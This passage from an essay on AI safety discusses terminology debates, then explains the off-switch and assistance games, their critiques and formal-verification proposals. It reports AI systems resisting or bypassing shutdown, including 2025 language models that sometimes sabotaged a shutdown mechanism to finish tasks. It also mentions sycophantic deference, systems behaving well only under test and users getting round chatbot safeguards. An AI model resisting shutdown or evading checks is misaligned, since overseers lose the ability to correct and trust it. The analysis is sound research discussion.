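Whether a new definition would change anyone's behaviour depends on the psychology of AI researchers. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways of influencing them. Extrinsic measures come from outside and restrict what developers may build or reward them for building something else. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build beneficial systems. Most earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures, but Baum thought intrinsic ones were at least as important, partly because developers' feelings about an outside rule can determine whether it works.

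He illustrates this with two laws. Most dog owners obey the law on cleaning up after their dogs, though the authorities rarely enforce it. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest for free speech.

The flag example concerns a ban, and Baum offers it only as something people sometimes believe. But a badly framed warning could plausibly backfire in the same way. A researcher who hears "AI safety" as an accusation that his work is unsafe may defend the work by denying the risk, and so come to oppose safety research. Russell had called roughly this kind of defensive denial tribalism.

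Baum's intrinsic measures include building social norms, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing the message attractively and attaching a stigma to AI that does not benefit society. Russell, who co-wrote the field's main textbook, combines several of these in his bridge analogy. He treats AI researchers as fellow engineers and implies that anyone who ignores the consequences is a bad engineer. Baum took most of his evidence from other subjects, such as environmental protection, because hardly anyone had studied how to persuade AI developers. His analysis is therefore more useful as a list of things to try than as proof that any of them work.

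In his 2018 paper, Baum suggested starting with present-day harms. He wrote that many AI researchers avoided talking about advanced future systems because they feared for their respectability and remembered the AI winters, but would more readily discuss biased software or the safety of self-driving cars. He expected that a habit of caring about social effects would survive as the technology advanced, much as norms against slavery and racism have lasted. That may be optimistic, since a developer who has learned to check software for bias could still think that loss of control is science fiction.

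### "AI accidents" in place of "AI risk"

A similar proposal circulated in 2017 among people worried about superintelligence. It suggested that they say "AI accidents" in many of the places where they had been saying "AI risk". The proposal defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", a definition taken from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

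The main attraction of the word "accident" was that it covered harms of any size. By this definition, accidents include courtroom software that has picked up racial bias, the Flash Crash, a household robot that cooks the cat and, at the extreme, a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective. Someone like Etzioni could agree that accidents are worth preventing while doubting that the largest ones will ever happen, whereas "AI risk" made many people think of extinction and reject the whole subject. Because accidents don't require malice, the word might also help dispel the image of evil robots. And a junior official could ask about accidents at a meeting without the embarrassment of raising human extinction.

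The proposal used Russell's bridge analogy for a nearly opposite purpose. Its premise was that engineers discuss collapses rather than "bridge risk", because a designer needs a clear idea of the event to prevent. Russell wanted AI researchers to follow bridge-builders in not mentioning failure, whereas this proposal was for them to describe failure as precisely as bridge-builders do. Engineers do both, leaving failure unmentioned when they describe their profession and specifying it when they check a design.

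Critics objected that the word "accident" would win agreement by misleading people about what they were agreeing to. A researcher might support preventing AI accidents with car crashes in mind, and later find he had endorsed a programme about superintelligence. The word also suggests a single mishap in a system that normally works well, which describes value misalignment poorly, and it does not cover deliberate misuse.

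The term "AI accident" needn't sound mild, but the rest of the sentence has to convey the size of the danger. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, said in 2012 that in his pessimistic moments he considered an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease.

Another objection was that a popular label attracts unrelated work. For example, much of robotics could apply for money to prevent AI accidents, because robots often bump into things. The critics also cited nanotechnology, a fashionable name that chemists had adopted for their own work even though Drexler had made it famous for something else. Supporters replied that research on advanced AI was more likely to lack money under a name of its own, because so many funders disliked it. Both sides could be right if the broader name brings in more money but most of it goes to other work.

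### Ng's "responsible AI"

Ng, who thought it far too early to worry about superintelligence, wanted to replace "AI safety" with "responsible AI" for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), a letter from the week of an international AI summit in Paris, he argued that to speak of "AI safety" is to blame the technology for what people do with it. He wrote that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. People can use it to make pornographic fakes or addictive products, and he wanted to remind them not to by speaking of "responsible AI".

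Ng recognised that some machines are dangerous in themselves, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He and Russell disagree about whether AI can be like that aeroplane. Russell's coffee robot would be dangerous even if its owner were entirely responsible, and if such machines are possible, the laptop is the wrong comparison. Ng's wording presupposes an answer, while the term "AI safety" leaves the question open, since researchers can study whether a technology is unsafe and find that it isn't.

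Ng also made a version of the funding argument that was about speed instead of money. He believed that the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, had slowed AI development in Europe without making anyone safer, because it spent time on "science-fiction AI fears". He thought a change of wording would "speed up AI's benefits". He gave no evidence that the summit had slowed anything, and he also blamed European regulation in the same paragraph.

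### What "beneficial" and "safety" include

Some people who liked Russell's aim objected to his word "beneficial." Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Conn that the word means different things to different people and that a technology rarely benefits everyone. John Havens, who ran an ethics project for the engineers' association IEEE, liked the word because its ambiguity means that anyone who uses it has to explain who benefits. He is right about proofs, since a theorem needs a definition, but a company can advertise almost any product as beneficial without explaining who benefits, because almost any product benefits someone.

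"Safety" may be no clearer. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers often define the field as preventing harm from AI, but in practice many reserve the name for work on catastrophes caused by future systems, or for work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation but excludes work that aims only to do good, so it is still narrower than "beneficial AI".

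They care about the boundary because it affects which papers researchers read, which projects get grants and which experts politicians consult. They also think that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text it learned from. A narrow definition also suits companies, which can profess concern about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the products they sell now.

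One worry about the broad definition is that work on preventing catastrophes would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would compete on its merits, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other projects. Their answer assumes a community that ranks projects by how much harm each will prevent. A real grant committee has to guess at that, and it can check a claim about reducing bias in today's software far more easily than a claim about machines that don't exist yet. The narrow definition may have protected research that could not have won that competition, whether or not it deserved to.

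The phrase's history suggests that any replacement would run into the same difficulties. People worried about extinction adopted the softer term "AI safety" around 2015, at least partly to make their subject respectable by associating it with problems such as self-driving cars. This worked well enough that some of them then needed a new phrase, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. One of the first two research directors of the British government's AI safety institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

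"Alignment" was for a time the more specific word for keeping a superintelligent machine from acting against people. Meanwhile, "AI safety" again came to suggest catastrophe, and some American politicians also associated it with left-wing politics, so some organisations switched to "AI security". By 2026 a researcher could describe his job as just alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", though five years earlier he might have swapped the two words.

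## The off-switch game and what it proves

"Provably beneficial" is the only label proposed for the field that implies a theorem. Russell and other researchers at Berkeley published one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), about a machine that a person may want to switch off. They wrote that the debate over whether machines would resist shutdown had relied largely on informal arguments, and referred readers to the Washington panel where Russell and Atkinson had clashed. FLI and the National Science Foundation helped fund the work, so a public agency was already supporting research on how to keep machines from disabling their off-switches.

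### Russell's three principles

The theorem belongs to a design that Russell sums up in three principles. In the 2019 version of Russell's slides, they are roughly:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

The 2017 slides used "values" instead of "preferences". The later term, "preferences", is safer because it includes ordinary wants, such as a cup of coffee, while "values" suggests ideals that people may fail to live up to.

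The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, is the departure from the standard model, but uncertainty alone does not change how a machine behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that can never learn more about its objective does best by averaging over the possibilities and acting as if the average were certain. Uncertainty changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more about its objective from something people do, such as reaching for the switch.

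Russell argues that a machine this unsure can still be useful. An order for coffee, he says, is evidence that the person values coffee more than the machine had assumed. The machine may not know what she thinks of the vase in the hall, but it doesn't need to know if it leaves the vase where it is. He argues that leaving things alone is usually safe because people have already arranged the world roughly to suit their preferences.

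### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the three principles into a formal problem, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and the following parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in, with a rule for how likely each next state is
- a set of actions for each player
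- a reward, R(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ), which depends on the state *s*, the person's action *a*, the machine's action *b*, and a parameter θ that describes the person's preferences
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the person observes θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

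R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Because the players share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, even though nobody programmed either to do so. This is the main difference from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine watches a person who behaves as though she were alone. For example, someone making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the machine where the spare filters are.

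An example from the paper, with figures from Russell's slides, shows how much teaching can be worth. A person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She slightly prefers staples, because θ is 0.49. She makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The machine starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

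If she ignores the machine, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. The machine infers that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only $1.00, but she gives up those two cents to show that she hardly cares which she gets. A machine that interprets her choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, for a total of $51.00. This works only if the machine treats her choice as a message, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a real system would have to deal with failures of coordination.

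Games in which several players have private information are extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only private information. Researchers can rewrite the game as a single-player decision problem in which the machine needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This simpler problem is still difficult, and for years researchers could solve only toy versions.

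### Why an uncertain machine leaves the switch alone

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

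A rational person allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring to her therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). The theorem states that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side of the inequality is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average must be at least E[U] and at least 0.

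Let G = E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit from the cases where the action is good, and L = E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm from the cases where it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − L, and deferring is worth G. If the machine would otherwise have acted, deferring gains it L, the harm that the person prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, deferring gains it G, the benefit that the person allows. The gain is therefore the smaller of G and L, which is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

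Suppose the machine believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The coffee robot disables its switch because shutdown can only get in the way of its objective. The uncertain machine's only objective is to do the person good, and a press of the switch is evidence that it was about to do harm. If the switch went off at random, it would give the machine no information about U, and deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

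Russell's 2019 slides show a diagram of the game and, beside it, a further theorem that the machine is "provably beneficial". This result follows almost automatically from the setup of the game. The machine can always switch itself off for a payoff of 0, so if it maximises the person's expected payoff and its beliefs are accurate, she cannot expect to do worse than 0. The same would be true of a machine that never deferred to anyone, provided its beliefs were accurate. The result about the switch is more important, because a working switch protects people against some of the faults that the benefit theorem assumes are absent.

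### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. She then lets through only a fraction 1 − *e* of the good actions, and also lets through a fraction *e* of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

G(1 − *e*) − L*e* = G − (G + L)*e*

In the example G is 6 and L is 8, which gives 6 − 14*e*. This beats switching off as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. In general, deferring wins while *e* is below the smaller of G and L divided by their sum. A machine that is more confident in its action tolerates far fewer mistakes:

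| Machine's belief about U | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, if the person never errs | Deferring wins while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0.43 |
| +10 with probability 0.95, otherwise −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 | never wins |

A machine that is certain of +10 gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if the person might stop it by mistake. The original paper also proves this, and gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't know when to press the switch.

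A constant error rate is a crude assumption, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a formula in which the chance that the person allows the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, she would wrongly stop an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time, but would wrongly allow one worth −20 only about 2 per cent of the time. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

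σ² × (how steeply her approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules its best guess)

A machine defers more readily to a human when it is unsure and when her choices depend strongly on what is good for her. It defers less when it strongly favours one option and expects her to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and showed that the machine's choice depends on five statistics.

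Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Designers therefore shouldn't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. Safety and usefulness conflict even in Russell's own model, although they mostly go together in bridge-building, his favourite comparison.

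### Obedience and learning

Some of the closest criticism of the theorem came from the same laboratory. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a machine that receives a series of orders and uses each one to learn what the person wants. It proved that the best possible machine obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. When she isn't, the machine serves her better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who has switched on manual driving by accident.

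In their simulations, the machine became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one. This suggests a worrying future in which a machine has learned everything it can about us and no longer defers to us. The usual reply is that such a machine would know what we want and do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that knowing someone's preferences is different from knowing the facts. If a person knows that the bridge ahead is closed and her self-driving car doesn't, the car still gains by letting her stop it.

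The reply is less convincing if the machine has other ways of learning. The theorem assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U, and the paper acknowledges that without this assumption the machine might disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide. In the example, if the machine could discover U with no loss of utility, learning first and then choosing would be worth 6, but deferring to a person who errs is worth 6 − 14*e*, so the machine would prefer to disable the switch if she ever made mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the lack of other sources of information as a condition of the theorem, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose decisions are rational enough to be informative.

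### Errors in the machine's own model

The machine learns by comparing a person's behaviour with a set of possible preferences its designers supplied, so it may misread her if the set leaves something out. For example, a kitchen robot's model of dinner might cover taste and cost but not allergies. If its owner orders the dull, expensive dish because it has no nuts, the robot can't explain the order by any preference in its model and treats it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a machine with missing features is less obedient than it should be, while one with superfluous features is more obedient. They advised designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to err on the side of obedience for now.

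Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how much harm a single programming error could do. In one of his games, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action therefore yields either a gain of 2 or a loss of 50. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1, and takes it whatever the person says.

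The disaster happens when the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, more than she can gain in the rest of the game. Adding an off-switch makes no difference, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-wire the machine to shut down on command, her average payoff can reach +0.9. Even then, a machine that can bypass the switch will do so.

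Carey objects more generally that the theorem requires most things to have gone right, even though people want an off-switch for when everything else has failed. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, checked module. A defender of assistance games could reply that the machine should also be uncertain about its own programming. Carey doubts this is practical, because no computer can reason about every possible world and set of values.

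Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives the fullest recent critique. It adapts an example of Russell's, in which a machine called Rob may book a hotel for Alice. Rob treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 40.5, so Rob asks. But there may be a small chance that Alice's answer does not reflect her real preference, because Rob misheard, or she was being polite or fooling herself. In this case G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit on *e* is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. If her answer is misleading more often than that, Rob books without asking.

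Neth points out that deferring differs from learning, because a machine that defers can no longer ignore the answer. When 2 per cent of answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but would book the hotel even if she refused. This distinction is a serious problem for the original argument, which relied on the general principle that free information never hurts.

Neth accepts that if Rob's starting beliefs are sensible, it is right to overrule an unreliable answer sometimes, when it has good reason to be confident. But the design was meant to spare people from having to write down their preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on its starting beliefs about those preferences, someone has to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also applies the argument to a larger decision, using an example from Russell's book in which a machine has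 a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. People would want the machine to ask first, however confident it was.

Neth also objects to the assumption that machines will have an incentive to learn. The principle that free information never hurts holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading. No real machine can be certain that it will update perfectly, since exact updating is too slow for large problems and any physical system can malfunction.

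He concludes that strong assumptions yield interesting theorems about machines that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover more machines but prove little. This is a fair description of the position so far, though it may be too pessimistic about theorems with explicit error rates. The limit on *e* guarantees less than the original theorem, but a designer can use it to work out how reliable the person has to be. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) claims much more broadly that no method can give people full control of advanced AI.

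### What the person cannot see

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the proposed action would do for her, but a highly capable machine might know far more about its plans than she does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell again co-wrote, examines the case where each side has private information. It finds that a machine may bypass the switch even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

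Their example is a machine that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has a piece of code that works on only one of the two, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
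| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall value is 1. They do better if the machine runs the older code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the newer code. She then knows from being asked that the code is the dangerous kind, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This raises the overall value to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

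The obvious remedy is for the machine to tell her which code it has. She could then make the right decision every time, which would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the machine could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that full disclosure restores deference in general. But in some of their games, partial remedies such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a short message make the machine defer less often. Full disclosure may be impossible for a powerful system, because nobody could read all the information it has.

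They also assume that asking is no burden, though people get tired of answering questions. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for each question and for each check that the person makes. In one version of the game, a machine that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only about the doubtful ones. When the machine always asks, the person can't tell from its requests which proposals to worry about, and she may end up stopping good ones.

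### Several people, and people who cannot choose

An assistance game has one person in it, but most machines affect many people, whose wishes can conflict. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues pointed out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply here. Under almost any reasonable way of combining people's wishes, someone can gain by misrepresenting his own. If a machine maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, a man who mildly prefers tea to coffee has a reason to act as though coffee disgusts him.

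The second paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), solves the problem in a special case. People first do some work for themselves, and the machine learns from watching what they choose. To pretend, the man now has to go without the coffee he would have liked. If people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work, they do best by behaving honestly. The result is clever, but it weakens as machines do more of the work, which is presumably why people build them.

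Even when people answer honestly, someone must decide how to weigh their answers. Russell suggests ignoring any preference for other people to suffer, including preferences that come from envy and pride. That may well be right, but its source is the designers' moral judgement, not anyone's observed behaviour. It is therefore slightly at odds with the claim that the machine simply serves the preferences people have.

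A single person may also be unable to rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) shows why this matters for the off-switch. It first proves a version of the original result for a machine that learns from a person's past choices. The machine always stays under her supervision if she is rational, but if her judgement is limited, it can do so only if it tracks its uncertainty about her preferences. A program that produces a single best guess, as ordinary neural networks do, does not meet this condition. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, concedes that the argument relies on both sides starting with the same beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

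They then consider a person who has to choose between two options she cannot compare, such as a job near her parents and a better one abroad. If forced to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The machine interprets this as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The remedy is to let her decline to choose, and to have the machine represent her values on several separate scales instead of one.

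This applies directly to language models, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, usually having to choose one from each pair, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If Benavoli and colleagues are right, some of the apparent noise in these choices comes from requiring people to choose one answer.

Their last proposal concerns machines that resist shutdown in order to finish a task. They would give a shutdown instruction "lexical priority", so no amount of success at the task could outweigh it, just as a dictionary lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. This would rule out the trade that makes the coffee robot dangerous, which is disobeying a shutdown instruction to finish its task. But infinite priorities can have odd effects when nothing is certain,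 because a machine that is never completely sure of obeying might spend all its effort on slightly improving the odds and never make the coffee.

### Attempts to build assistance-game systems

For almost a decade there was little to test. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve assistance games that no longer required the person to be rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the simulated person did begin to teach the machine, and the machine began to interpret the lessons. Even so, experiments before 2025 typically involved about ten possible goals in a small two-dimensional grid.

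The most substantial test is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), another paper written with Russell. It uses a version of Minecraft in which a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. The player and the assistant both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

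An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated guessing from acting in a system called AssistanceZero. It uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to search ahead through possible actions. With a simulated player, it built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158.

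They also needed a realistic simulated player to train the assistant. Simulated players that simply maximised their reward predicted real players' behaviour poorly, which is a practical reason for caution about theorems that assume rational people. The best simulation combined some planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five volunteers.

Human players then built houses under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to copy a human expert, and with the expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They especially liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

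This is good evidence that uncertainty about a person's goal can make a machine more helpful, and it supports Russell's claim that his approach produces better AI and not only safer AI. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody in the game had an off-switch to press and the worst possible mistake was a misplaced block. The copying assistant also represented only the first stage of the usual language model training, because the researchers found no straightforward way to apply full RLHF to the game. When they rewarded an assistant only for its own blocks, it became slightly more active, but they warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

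Exact solutions are also becoming possible for some assistance games. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of these games in which the person's first move can reveal her goal completely, if she chooses it to be informative and the machine reads it that way. The rest of the game is then easy to solve, as they confirmed on a simple block-building task. The paperclip example also depends on the person choosing a move that informs the machine about her goal.

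### How far the theorem applies to language models

The off-switch theorem offers no guarantee about today's language models, because it concerns a machine that maximises a person's expected payoff under explicit uncertainty about what she wants. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Unlike an assistance game, RLHF rewards a model for answers that people like, and people can like an answer that is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues add that scoring one answer at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

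The machine in the theorem defers to a person because the person is likely to be right, and it would stop deferring to someone who was usually wrong. Language models also defer to people, but often for a different reason. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat any challenge as a sign that its first answer was wrong, because its training rewarded agreement. It may then back down even when the person is mistaken. A model that agrees with everybody looks as obedient as the machine in the theorem, but its agreement is not evidence that it is uncertain about what people want.

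Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which some language models resisted shutdown. Researchers gave the models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they began the next one. Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. These results weaken the old objection that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody gave it a survival instinct. They don't refute the theorem, since nobody built the models to play an assistance game.

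Researchers have begun to adapt the theory. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) reports that language-model agents often make confident assumptions about a user's wishes early in a conversation and fail to recover from them. In its method, the model lists its guesses about the user's goals in ordinary language and revises them as the conversation continues. This brought the agents' behaviour closer to users' preferences in three kinds of task. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) teaches a programming assistant to complete predictable code and stop where the person has a real choice to make, without guessing at the person's goals.

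Laidlaw and colleagues have sketched a way to train a language model directly on an assistance game. The model would chat with a simulated user, played by another language model, whose task it could not see. A third model would judge at the end whether the task was complete. The assistant would benefit from asking questions, but not from merely appearing to succeed, as long as the judge could tell the difference. Any theorem about the result would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real people and how often the judge was right.

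## Guarantees by formal verification

Other researchers want a guarantee that holds whatever a machine believes about people's preferences. They would write down what the machine must never do and prove that it never will. Engineers have used this kind of formal verification for decades on computer chips and critical software. Unlike the off-switch theorem, which concerns a machine's reasons for obeying people, a verified limit should hold even for a machine that has no such reasons.

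### Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called this approach the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. Omohundro, a computer scientist, had been working on the idea since at least 2013. They argued that no machine, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A superintelligent machine could therefore find the proof and a short program that people understand could check it, and it wouldn't matter whether the machine shared our goals.

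The main tool is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a written specification, and a computer can check that proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into hardware as well. In their example, a terrorist group asks an AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. If the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones all required a proof of safety to work, the group would have to get past every one of these checks.

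They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and expect AI to do most of the rest. They also expect that most of the finished programs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside for proofs. A network might discover how to do a task, and other tools would then convert what it had learned into ordinary code. They call this view controversial, and relying on it is a large risk, because the systems people most want guarantees about are neural networks.

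Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements before anyone tries to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". One example is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even a system proven to meet such a requirement can be unsafe. They mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have been valid, but not very reassuring, because the code was so easy to guess.

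They want regulators to require safety proofs for dangerous AI, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. They expect this to bring large private investments in safety, because drug regulation makes companies pay for clinical trials. This is a version of the mitigation argument in which the law makes safety a condition of entering the market. It also comes close to what Atkinson feared, since a company with a useful system but no proof would have to leave it switched off.

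### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathered several proposals of this kind into one framework. Its seventeen authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. At the Bletchley Park summit, which Ng thought had wasted time on science fiction, four of the seventeen, including Russell, had discovered how similar their plans were.

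The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, or at least a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Take an insulin pump whose doses are chosen by an AI system (the figures are invented and far too simple for real use). The world model is that each unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by somewhere between 20 and 50 points, and that exercise may lower it by up to 20 more. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 70, roughly where low blood sugar starts to be a danger. If the level is now *g* and the AI proposes *d* units, the verifier works out the worst case and approves the dose only if

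*g* − 50*d* − 20 ≥ 70, which means *d* ≤ (*g* − 90)/50

At a level of 240, this allows up to 3 units. If the AI requests 4, the worst case is a level of 20, which could kill the patient, so the verifier rejects the request. The check doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at the number. This is the framework's main attraction, because it lets people use an AI system that nobody understands.

But a pump that never gives insulin also passes this test, even though the patient will eventually die. Suppose the designers add that each dose must bring her level down to 180 or lower. Since a unit might lower it by only 20, this requires *d* ≥ (*g* − 180)/20. At 240, a dose of exactly 3 units meets both requirements. At 300, the first requirement allows at most 4.2 units and the second requires at least 6, so no dose passes. Somebody must then learn more about how this patient responds to insulin, or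 settle for a weaker guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | Middle of the scale | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | assumptions hidden in the training data | causal models that human experts have audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | none | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want, in all contexts |
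| Verifier | no numerical guarantee | automated search for inputs that cause failures | a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The pump does well on this scale only because its task is so small.

They think testing is useful but insufficient. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A tester has to find each weakness before an attacker does, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. They also give some history of bridges, Russell's favourite comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

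### When the world model is wrong

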